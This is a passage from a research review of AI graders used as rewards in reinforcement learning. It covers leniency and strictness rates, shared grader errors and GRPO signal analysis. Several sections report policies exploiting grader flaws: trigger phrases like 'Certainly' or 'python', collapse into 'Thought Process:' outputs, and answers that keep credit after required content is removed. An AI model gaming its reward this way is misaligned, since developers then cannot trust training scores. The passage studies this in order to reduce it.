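| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
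| GPT-5-nano | 7.7 | 2.9 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

Weaker graders err mostly by passing criteria they should fail. False passes range from 1% to 37% of verdicts across graders, while false fails never exceed 7%. Qwen3-30B-A3B almost never rejects a criterion that the panel accepts, because it accepts so many. The strongest graders differ in the direction of their errors. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro agree with the rest of the panel about equally often on the medical answers, but GPT-5.4 errs mainly by rejecting and Gemini 3 Pro mainly by accepting.

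*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, cites GPT-4o-mini's figures from this table as evidence that rubric graders fail mostly by accepting. Most of the errors are false passes, but the graded answers came from a small model and left many criteria unmet, which created more opportunities for false passes. In a separate sample of the rubrics, the same small model met criteria worth roughly 30% of the total weight. If about 30% of the criteria were met here too, GPT-OSS-120B credited about 7% of the unmet medical criteria and rejected about 11% of the met ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures would be about 15% and 23%.

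On this rough estimate, both graders were harsher on good medical work than they were generous to bad work. The weakest grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is still lenient after the correction. It would have credited about half of the unmet medical criteria and rejected only 3% of the met ones. GPT-4o-mini also remains lenient in science, where it would have credited about 28% of the unmet criteria and rejected about 15% of the met ones.

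These figures all measure leniency relative to the panel, which may itself be lenient or strict. When compared with medical and science experts, the individual panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, which the paper describes as similar to the agreement between human experts on comparable tasks. GPT-OSS-120B fell within that range and GPT-4o-mini below it. But macro-F1 combines errors of giving too much credit with errors of giving too little, so it can't show whether the panel credits more than a doctor would.

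### Essays and rating scales

AI graders tend to mark essays lower than people do. Sunkavalli had twelve models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five competencies worth 1,000 points in total. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored every essay it was given at least three times. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and tests before collecting any data, which makes it harder to choose favorable analyses afterwards.

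Eleven of the twelve graders marked the Portuguese essays more strictly than humans did, by 23 points (Nova 2 Lite) to 189 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Only Llama 3.3-70B was more lenient, by 30 points. Differences this large can change who passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under human marking but failed under Nova Lite, which marked 148 points too low on average.

The human marks came from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and the data do not identify the markers, who may have been generous. The English essays provide a better comparison because two trained raters marked each one. All eleven AI graders were stricter than these raters on all four sets of essays, by an average of 12 to 31% of the scoring range. The two raters' averages differed by about 1%.

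A grader's strictness, however, can vary with the language, the wording of the rubric and the model version. Llama 3.3-70B, the lenient grader in Portuguese, scored the English essays too low by 19% of the scoring range. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed how the graders ranked by strictness, but rewording the Portuguese one did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did.

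Repeating the grading doesn't help with an offset. Suppose grader $j$ scores essay $i$ several times. Each score can be split into four parts:

$$x_{ijr} = q_i + b_j + d_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

Here $q_i$ is the essay's quality, $b_j$ is the grader's constant offset, $d_{ij}$ is its additional offset on this particular essay, and $e_{ijr}$ is the random variation in call $r$. Averaging $k$ calls divides the variance of the last part by $k$ and leaves the other three parts unchanged. In Sunkavalli's data the random part had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging ten calls would reduce it to about 14, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores would still be 189 points below the human marks. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the models' output less random, changed their average scores by no more than 9 points.

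The offset may also vary with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, AI graders scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is a statistical artifact, because human marks contain errors. The essays with the lowest marks include some that were marked too low, and any second marker would tend to score those higher. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one rater's marks and compared the AI scores with the other rater's. In two of the four sets, the graders still scored weak essays higher and strong essays lower than the other rater did. The effect disappeared in another set and reversed in the last. Subtracting a single number would correct only some graders on some tasks.

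The audit also looked for a halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression of an essay influences all its separate marks. Sunkavalli measured how closely the marks for different qualities moved together after accounting for the essay's overall quality. In the planned comparison, the correlation was 0.26 for AI graders and 0.15 for trained human raters. The gap barely exceeded the margin set in advance, and the comparison was between Portuguese essays and English ones. In a later check that used the same English essays and qualities for both, no AI grader showed more halo than the more affected human rater. Sunkavalli leaves open whether AI graders show a stronger halo effect than human raters.

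AI graders also mark down work other than essays. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested graders on nine sets of human-judged work, such as chemistry answers, chatbot replies and learners' essays. Seven of the sets used mostly graded levels instead of yes or no. On six of these, all three language models gave lower levels on average than the human raters did. The gap was largest on essays by English learners, where 36% of the human raters' marks were in the top two levels, compared with at most about 4% of any language model's.

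Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that human raters follow conventions that the rubric doesn't mention. For example, the learners' grammar scale describes its top level as native-like. A rater who mostly reads learners' essays might give that level to a very good one, while a grader that applies the label literally would almost never use it. If so, these graders are strict because they follow the rubric's wording. This explanation is tentative, because Rao and Callison-Burch developed it after seeing the errors and haven't yet tested it by changing the rubric.

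### Errors that graders share

Adding more graders can cancel out one grader's lean only if the graders make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with two very different kinds of grader: the three language models, which can reason before giving a verdict, and two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model reads the work and the criteria, then returns a probability for each permitted answer, with no written reasoning.

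The researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded levels, which gave 84 errors per decision model. They then checked whether each of the three language models made the same errors, for 252 comparisons per decision model.

| Decision model | Errors repeated by the language models | Expected if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 96.0% (242 of 252) | 50.3% |
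| Decider | 86.5% (218 of 252) | 47.9% |

The expected figures are high because they account for each language model's tendencies. They measure how often the model gave the same wrong level to other work with the same criterion and human label. A general tendency to mark low can't explain the excess over these figures, so the graders must be responding to the same features of particular answers. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors.

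"Errors" here means departures from the human label, and some labels are doubtful. Where several people had rated the work, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The graders' scores and the raters' average may reflect different defensible readings of those items. Rounding also changed the result on the learners' essays, where the Decider was 0.46 levels too strict when the researchers rounded halfway averages up and almost exactly right when they rounded them down. But the language models also repeated errors on items where all the raters agreed, which disagreement can't explain.

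Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much independent information as two. In the studies above that use graders to check graders, three panel members who reject a criterion together, or 55 of 60 graders who accept an answer, therefore provide less assurance than their number suggests.

### Graders that mostly reject

Programs that compare an answer with a key by fixed rules usually err towards rejection. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker for maths problems wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model checking the same benchmark accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, is 0.90 for the program and 0.50 for the model. Another study found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by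 rule-based checkers were correct. Most of these correct answers had been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation.

Some learned graders also reject many correct answers. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained to score maths solutions, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The researchers created the wrong answers by corrupting solutions, so the errors may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. The grader could therefore pass more wrong answers in practice, but the corruption wouldn't explain why it rejected so many correct ones.

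Grading programs can also be lenient if they check only part of what matters. A set of software tests passes any program that handles the cases in it. On one coding benchmark, the original tests accepted 15.3% of sampled programs that a larger set of tests rejected, and about half of those programs were actually wrong. When language models wrote new tests to cover missing cases, 61.9% of the new tests wrongly rejected the known correct solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker is too lenient or too strict depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model.

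The evidence on AI graders fits that conclusion better than it fits a general rule of leniency. Models tend to pass too much work when they give yes-or-no verdicts with a short prompt, and weak models also do this with rubrics. The same kinds of model mark too low on many rating scales. Because these studies also differ in their tasks and in how generous their human markers were, the answer format may not be the cause of the difference.

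A grader's leniency can also change with the work it grades. In another study in the survey, a model judged answers without a reference. As the models writing the answers became stronger, its false-pass rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) rose from 32% to 83%. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. A false-pass rate measured on a weak model's answers may therefore be far too low for a stronger model, including the same model later in its training.

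## What do false passes and false fails each do to training?

A grader that makes random mistakes still trains a policy in the right direction, as long as it passes good answers more often than bad ones. But when mistakes depend on features of the answer, the policy can gain reward by learning to produce features that cause false passes and avoid those that cause false fails. Training therefore tends to make these false passes more common and these false fails rarer.

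### Random errors

Suppose a grader gives each answer a single verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and its mistakes depend only on whether the answer is good. Let $z_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is good and 0 if it is bad, let $a$ be the false-pass rate and let $b$ be the false-fail rate. A bad answer passes with probability $a$ and a good one with probability $1-b$. The expected reward, meaning the average over many gradings, is therefore

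$$\mathbb{E}[r_i \mid z_i] = a + (1-a-b)\,z_i = a + J z_i$$

where $J$ is Youden's J. The expected average reward of a group is $a + J\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the share of good answers in it. Training compares each answer with that average, and the subtraction removes the constant:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i - \bar r] = J\,(z_i - \bar z)$$

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader with a J of 0.68 gives a signal in the same direction but 68% as strong. At a J of 0, the grader passes good and bad answers equally often, so the policy has nothing to learn from. Below 0, it rewards bad answers more often than good ones.

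GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a share $s$ of the policy's answers is good, the grader passes a share $q = a + Js$ of all the answers, and the standard deviation of its verdicts is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good answer's advantage is then, on average, $J/\sigma$ higher than a bad answer's.

Because of this division, a model can learn at different speeds from two graders with the same J. A lenient grader that passes 30% of bad answers and fails 2% of good ones has a J of 0.68, and so does a strict grader that passes 2% of bad answers and fails 30% of good ones.

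| | Lenient, 10% good | Strict, 10% good | Lenient, 90% good | Strict, 90% good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate | 36.8% | 8.8% | 91.2% | 63.2% |
| $J/\sigma$ | 1.41 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| Groups of eight with identical verdicts | 3% | 48% | 48% | 3% |
| Average gap over all groups of eight | 1.29 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.29 |

When only 10% of answers are good, the strict grader passes few answers, but 80% of its passes are deserved, compared with 27% for the lenient grader. Its normalized signal is therefore larger. However, 48% of its groups get no pass and so contribute nothing to training. The last row averages over all groups, including these, and there the strict grader's lead shrinks from 70% to 24%.

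When 90% of answers are good, the advantage shifts to the lenient grader. Fails are now the rare, informative verdicts, and 80% of the lenient grader's fails are deserved. Its wasted groups are those in which every answer passes. So with random errors and equal J, a policy learns faster from a strict grader while it is weak and from a lenient one once it is good. A training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation would get the same average signal from both.

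Wasted groups can stop training altogether. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. With a plain prompt, the model got 0.08% of answers right, so about 99.4% of groups of eight would contain no right answer, and a run of 6,400 groups would yield about 40 useful ones. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then carried a signal. A false fail does the most harm when right answers are rare, because it can remove the only one in a group.

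### How much random error training tolerates

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran tests to see which programs were correct, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each row below averages five runs of 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Problems solved after training |
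| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J determined whether the model improved, as the theory predicts. Rad and colleagues also argue that noise affects the rate of learning but not its "fate". On their account, training with a grader whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps to reach the same point as training with a perfect one. The experiment is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the runs ended before the noisy ones could catch up.

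At a J of 0.3, false passes harm training more than false fails. Rad and colleagues' analysis of late training predicts the opposite, although they say the result supports it. In that analysis, the share of bad answers after $t$ steps eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ when there are no false fails and only to $1/t$ when there are some, so the grader with only false passes should finish faster. A likely explanation is that these runs never got near the late stage. At 13% accuracy, the calculation used for the table of lenient and strict graders gives the grader with only false fails a signal about a quarter stronger than the grader with only false passes. If this explanation is right, the greater harm from false passes in this experiment applies to weak policies and might reverse for strong ones.

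Moderate random grading error often reduces the gains from training very little. When Hou flipped 10% of verdicts, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that exact grading gave. With 30% flipped, two runs kept 61% and 83%, measured on a different set of questions. The same grader did much more damage when Hou used it to choose the best of 32 finished answers, where flipping 10% of verdicts left only 57% of the possible gain. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, whereas choosing one answer depends on the few that score highest, so a single false pass can be the answer chosen.

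The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, they sometimes flipped every test result for all 16 answers to a problem at once. With up to 20% of these groups flipped, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the score under exact grading, and with 30% it was about 2 points lower. These are averages over a few runs and 90 validation problems, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Peak scores fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%.

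Flipping every result in a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens to 20% of groups, 80% still push the policy the right way and 20% push it the wrong way, so the average push is 60% of the original. Flipping results independently scrambles the order within each group. With 10% of individual test results flipped, the peak score was 0.854, compared with 0.900 for exact grading and 0.891 when 10% of whole groups were flipped. At the same flip rate, both kinds of noise give an answer the same expected reward, so the formula $a + Jz$ can't explain the difference. GRPO normalizes the actual verdicts in each group, which the expected reward doesn't determine.

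Real graders' errors probably fall somewhere between these patterns. A checker that can't read a certain notation is likely to reject several right answers to the same question. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Gupta and Joshi look for this in answers from Qwen2.5 models. They report a correlation of 0.53 between failures in groups of eight, although part of it may reflect how hard each question was.

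Gupta and Joshi also found limits to this tolerance. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% flipped, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. In another study, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. That study used a KL penalty, a common precaution that penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. In Rad and colleagues' own theory, a policy under such a penalty settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so longer training wouldn't make up the loss.

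### Errors the policy can exploit

The random-error analysis treats $a$ and $b$ as fixed, but training can change the false-pass rate. Suppose a grader's only mistake is to pass any answer about ibuprofen that ends with the stock safety notice, and 5% of the policy's bad answers end that way. The grader's false-pass rate is 5% and its J is 0.95, close to perfect. But because the grader always passes answers with the notice, training makes the notice more common. Once every bad answer ends with it, the false-pass rate is 100% and J is 0.

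Systematic false fails, unlike systematic false passes, usually become less common during training. If the grader rejects good answers that use bullet points, the policy gets more reward for writing paragraphs, and the false-fail rate drops as it learns to do so.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error on a task where the researchers could control the grader completely. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program checked the answers exactly, and the researchers then added one type of error at a time. After 500 training steps, they tested each model on 500 new sums with exact grading.

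| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Fails right answers that don't use that layout | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
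| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting nearly right answers stalled both models. The false-pass rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, after which nearly every answer passed and few groups provided a training signal. The models kept what they had learned, since getting close to the right answer requires much of the same arithmetic, but training did little to make their answers exact.

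Under the "Certainly" rule, the models started with the word and then solved the sum, mostly correctly, but under the "python" rule they wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. In each case, the model learned a whole way of answering that tends to go with the keyword, rather than just inserting the word into its usual answer. The way of answering that goes with "python" was useless for these sums.

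Systematic false fails mostly just delayed learning. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every right answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that confused the program identifying the language. Both then kept improving at arithmetic. But a policy can avoid a false fail only if some other good answer would pass. Egashira and colleagues point out that if the grader rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, the policy can learn nothing about those questions.

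Failing a random half of OLMo's right answers lowered its final accuracy by 13.5 points, more than twice the drop from passing half of its wrong ones, even though J is 0.5 in both cases. For Qwen, passing wrong answers did slightly more harm. OLMo's result would fit the pattern in which leniency does less harm once most answers are right, but Qwen was also right most of the time by then. The finding that false passes do more harm at equal J therefore doesn't hold for every model and task, at least when the errors are random.

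### What makes a false pass dangerous

To explain why one keyword caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues use a quantity they call the trigger's conditional advantage. It takes the answers that contain the trigger and averages the advantages a perfect grader would give them:

$$C = \frac{\sum_i h_i\,A_i^{\text{true}}}{\sum_i h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and $A_i^{\text{true}}$ is the answer's advantage under perfect grading. The value is positive if answers with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. The other factor is how often the trigger appears before training, because training can't reinforce something the policy never writes.

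They tested this with three-word phrases. They picked phrases that appeared in 5 to 15% of 10,240 answers by the untrained model, then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, using a grader that passed any answer containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase that earns a pass | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
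| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with good answers led to a plateau whether they were common or fairly rare, because the policy picked them up while learning to do the sums. Phrases associated with bad answers led to a collapse if they were common. One of these, "Reason step by", comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Rare phrases of this kind, such as "let me verify", did almost no harm because the policy stopped using them as it learned the task, before it could exploit them.

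This makes the damage hard to predict from a grader's error rate. In another test, the researchers accepted nearly right answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, so the false-pass rate started lower, but training went worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo. The one-sided rule presumably teaches the model to overshoot or undershoot. The damage also depends on the starting model. A version of Qwen2.5 that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, and the rule that had destroyed the other two models had no effect on it.

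A trigger must also work reliably. When "python" earned a pass only half the time, the policies stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with exact grading. When it earned a pass 80% of the time, they learned much more slowly but didn't collapse completely. An AI grader that wrongly passes a trick only occasionally may therefore be much safer than one that always does, even though both have the same flaw.

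The researchers planted these errors, but policies also find unplanted ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI grader that tended to accept answers starting with a stock phrase about reasoning. After training against it, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the grader accepted. Systematic false passes don't always cause collapse. In one study, incomplete tests for Python problems raised the training score by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, apparently because the policy couldn't learn to write programs that were wrong in just the ways the tests missed.

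Plesner and colleagues also replaced their tests with AI graders, which read the program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the grader gave kept rising. Both graders passed more than 90% of the correct results, so false fails don't explain the gap. The smaller grader gave more false passes, which suggests that the policy learned to exploit it, but the researchers did only one run per grader and didn't identify what the policy was exploiting.

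### What false fails cost

False fails rarely make a policy worse, but they waste training, mostly at the start and on hard questions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *TinyV*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 difficult maths problems with a rule-based checker, then had two language models recheck the answers it had rejected. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight attempts at 50% of problems. The policy had actually failed every attempt at only about 35%, and had solved the other 15% at least once without getting credit. On average the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all answers, and by the end of training roughly half of the problems had had a correct answer rejected at least once.

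Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model, TinyV, to review every answer the checker rejected. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.5% over four benchmarks with TinyV, compared with 51.8% without it.

| Benchmark | Checker alone | Checker with TinyV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, which the researchers built from questions whose answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, the policy trained with false fails did about as well. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 2.8 points on average, and its AMC score also improved by almost 5 points. The main harm from false fails in this study was thus that the policy learned less about the kinds of question its checker handled badly. For an AI grader with a strict reading, the equivalent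 would be good answers worded in an unexpected way.

TinyV can only turn fails into passes, so it must add some false passes. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues don't report how many. The net effect was still positive here, probably because the added false passes were few or hard to exploit.

### Precision or J?

Researchers disagree about whether a developer should try to improve a grader's precision or its J. Precision is the share of the grader's passes that are deserved, while J gives equal weight to the false-pass rate and the false-fail rate. The two graders in the example both have a J of 0.68, but when 10% of answers are good, the strict one has a precision of 80% and the lenient one 27%.

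The best argument for precision is that a policy can exploit grading errors. It can turn an occasional false pass into its standard answer, whereas it tends to learn to avoid answers that are wrongly failed. Rad and colleagues' result at a J of 0.3 also favors avoiding false passes, which they call "especially dangerous", although their first recommendation is to measure J.

The argument for J over precision is that a grader can have perfect precision while passing almost nothing. A grader that passes 5% of good answers and no bad ones has a precision of 100% but a J of 0.05. If 10% of the policy's answers are good, 96% of groups of eight get no pass, and training makes little progress. Precision also depends on how many of the policy's answers are good. When that share rises from 10% to 90%, the lenient grader's precision rises from 27% to 97%, even though it grades the same way.

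Gupta and Joshi list this as an open disagreement and cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice to put precision first. In the current version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues say that their experiment can't settle the question. They tried 25 combinations of false-pass and false-fail rates. For each group, they randomly decided whether to turn all fails into passes and, separately, whether to turn all passes into fails. If neither change happens, the group's advantages stay the same. If both happen, the advantages reverse. If only one happens, all the verdicts are the same and the policy learns nothing from the group. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of each outcome, so a lenient grader and its strict counterpart give the policy the same mixture of signals. The experiment also kept a penalty for answers without a proper code block, but that doesn't separate the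 two kinds of error either.

A better test would introduce errors on individual answers, hold J constant, and compare lenient and strict graders on both weak and strong policies. Rad and colleagues did part of this, with one small model at one value of J. Even a complete test would settle the question only for random errors. Measuring J or precision before training would not have distinguished the harmless phrase "let me verify" from a phrase that the policy later exploits. To tell them apart, a developer has to know which features of an answer trigger a false pass and whether the policy can produce them. Methods that correct the reward for known error rates have the same weakness, because they assume that the rates stay constant.

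Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can establish which answers are right. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. With rubric grading, an answer gets a verdict on each of several criteria, so all the answers in a group should get the same score less often, and a strict grader should waste fewer groups. But rubric graders' mistakes look less random than flipped verdicts. The graders mostly err by crediting answers that leave out part of what a criterion requires, and a policy trained on their scores could learn to write such answers.

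## What happens when a model is trained against a lenient rubric grader?

A policy trained against a weak rubric grader tends to improve for a while, then its training score keeps rising after its answers stop improving. The most detailed evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained the same policy against a weak and a strong grader and had their reference panel regrade its answers during training.

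The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model whose answers they had used to compare graders. Each run used either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, and each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. The strong grader costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still train with weak ones. They trained the model with each grader in each field, for four runs in total, and kept all other settings the same.

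The panel did not influence the reward. Its score can differ from the training grader's only because the two reached different verdicts on individual criteria, since everything else about the grading was the same.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer the same 300 test prompts. They then looked for new credit, meaning criteria that the training grader credited at this check but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credit that all three panel models reject:

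$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, U_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if its credit is new and 0 otherwise, and $U_k$ is 1 if the panel rejects it unanimously and 0 otherwise. The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt.

Take an invented rubric with four criteria for the man with back pain, and compare the policy's answers at steps 100 and 125.

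| Criterion | Weight | Grader, step 100 | Grader, step 125 | Panel, step 125 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains the main risks and advises seeing a doctor | 5 | not met | met | all three reject |
| Gives the maximum daily dose | 3 | not met | met | all three accept |
| Suggests paracetamol because it is gentler on the stomach | 2 | not met | met | two reject, one accepts |
| Asks what other medicines he takes | 4 | met | met | all three reject |

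The new credit totals 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 points, and the panel unanimously rejects 5 of them, so the exploitation rate is 50%. The last criterion doesn't count because the grader had already credited it at step 100, although that credit is just as undeserved. The paracetamol criterion counts as deserved because one panel model accepted it. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 70%.

In the experiment, the rate rose under the weak grader and stayed roughly level under the strong one. The middle column below gives a rough estimate of how much of each grader's credit was undeserved before training. It uses the error rates Mahmoud and colleagues measured for each grader and assumes, as before, that the untrained policy met about 30% of the criteria.

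| Training grader and field | Undeserved credit before training (estimate) | Exploitation rate during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 31% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 44% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 15% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 17% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger grader reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. However, the policy may not have learned to exploit the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, at all. Estimates suggest that this grader's new credit was wrong only slightly more often than its credit before training. Doubtful criteria could explain the small difference, because the grader's verdicts on them flip back and forth, and each return to "met" counts as new credit.

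The rate can also rise when undeserved gains stay the same but deserved gains shrink. Suppose the policy gains 60 points of deserved credit and 40 of undeserved credit between two checks early in training. If it later gains only 20 deserved points and another 40 undeserved ones between checks, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. Some of the rise under GPT-4o-mini probably happened this way, since the policy's real progress slowed. But slower progress isn't the whole explanation, because Mahmoud and colleagues also found that training produced more of the same grading mistakes, mostly credit for partly met or merely implied requirements.

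### Better at first, then worse

Training against the weak grader improved the policy. In medicine, the panel's score for its answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 by step 250 and was 0.35 at step 450. The training score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to the end or very near it, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop training.

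Mahmoud and colleagues ran a check that doesn't depend on the panel by testing both medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

For the first 50 steps, the weak grader was as useful as the strong one. At step 200, the policy trained with the weak grader had improved 88% as much as the one trained with the strong grader. It then lost about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss, but their scores give 19%.) The final policy was still clearly better than the untrained one. In this experiment, a developer who used the cheaper, weak grader and stopped at step 200 would have got most of the benefit.

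When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers, larger policies (Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters) also started at an exploitation rate near 39% and ended about 25 percentage points higher. The panel scored the larger policies' answers higher, but the weak grader's training scores converged to similar levels across models, so they did not reflect this difference in quality.

### Credit for content that isn't there

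Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, saw a steeper decline. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader in one run and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in another. In both runs the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) declined. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three models agreed.

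To find out what the training graders were crediting, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met the criterion from one copy and general remarks from the other. The table shows how often each kind of copy still earned credit.

| Grader | Required content deleted | General remarks deleted |
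| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The answers kept most of their credit after the required content was deleted, when they should have lost nearly all of it. A policy could therefore drop the content and lose little reward. GPT-5.4-mini withheld credit more often than the other grader, but it still credited more than two thirds of these answers. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some of them, which would make both graders look somewhat worse than they are.

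Undeserved credit on one criterion can make training reinforce an answer it should discourage. Suppose four answers to the ibuprofen question deserve 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, but the grader gives one of the weaker answers 1.0. The group's average is then 0.75, and training makes that answer more likely because it scored 0.25 above the average. With correct grading, the average would be 0.625, and training would make the same answer less likely because it scored 0.125 below the average.

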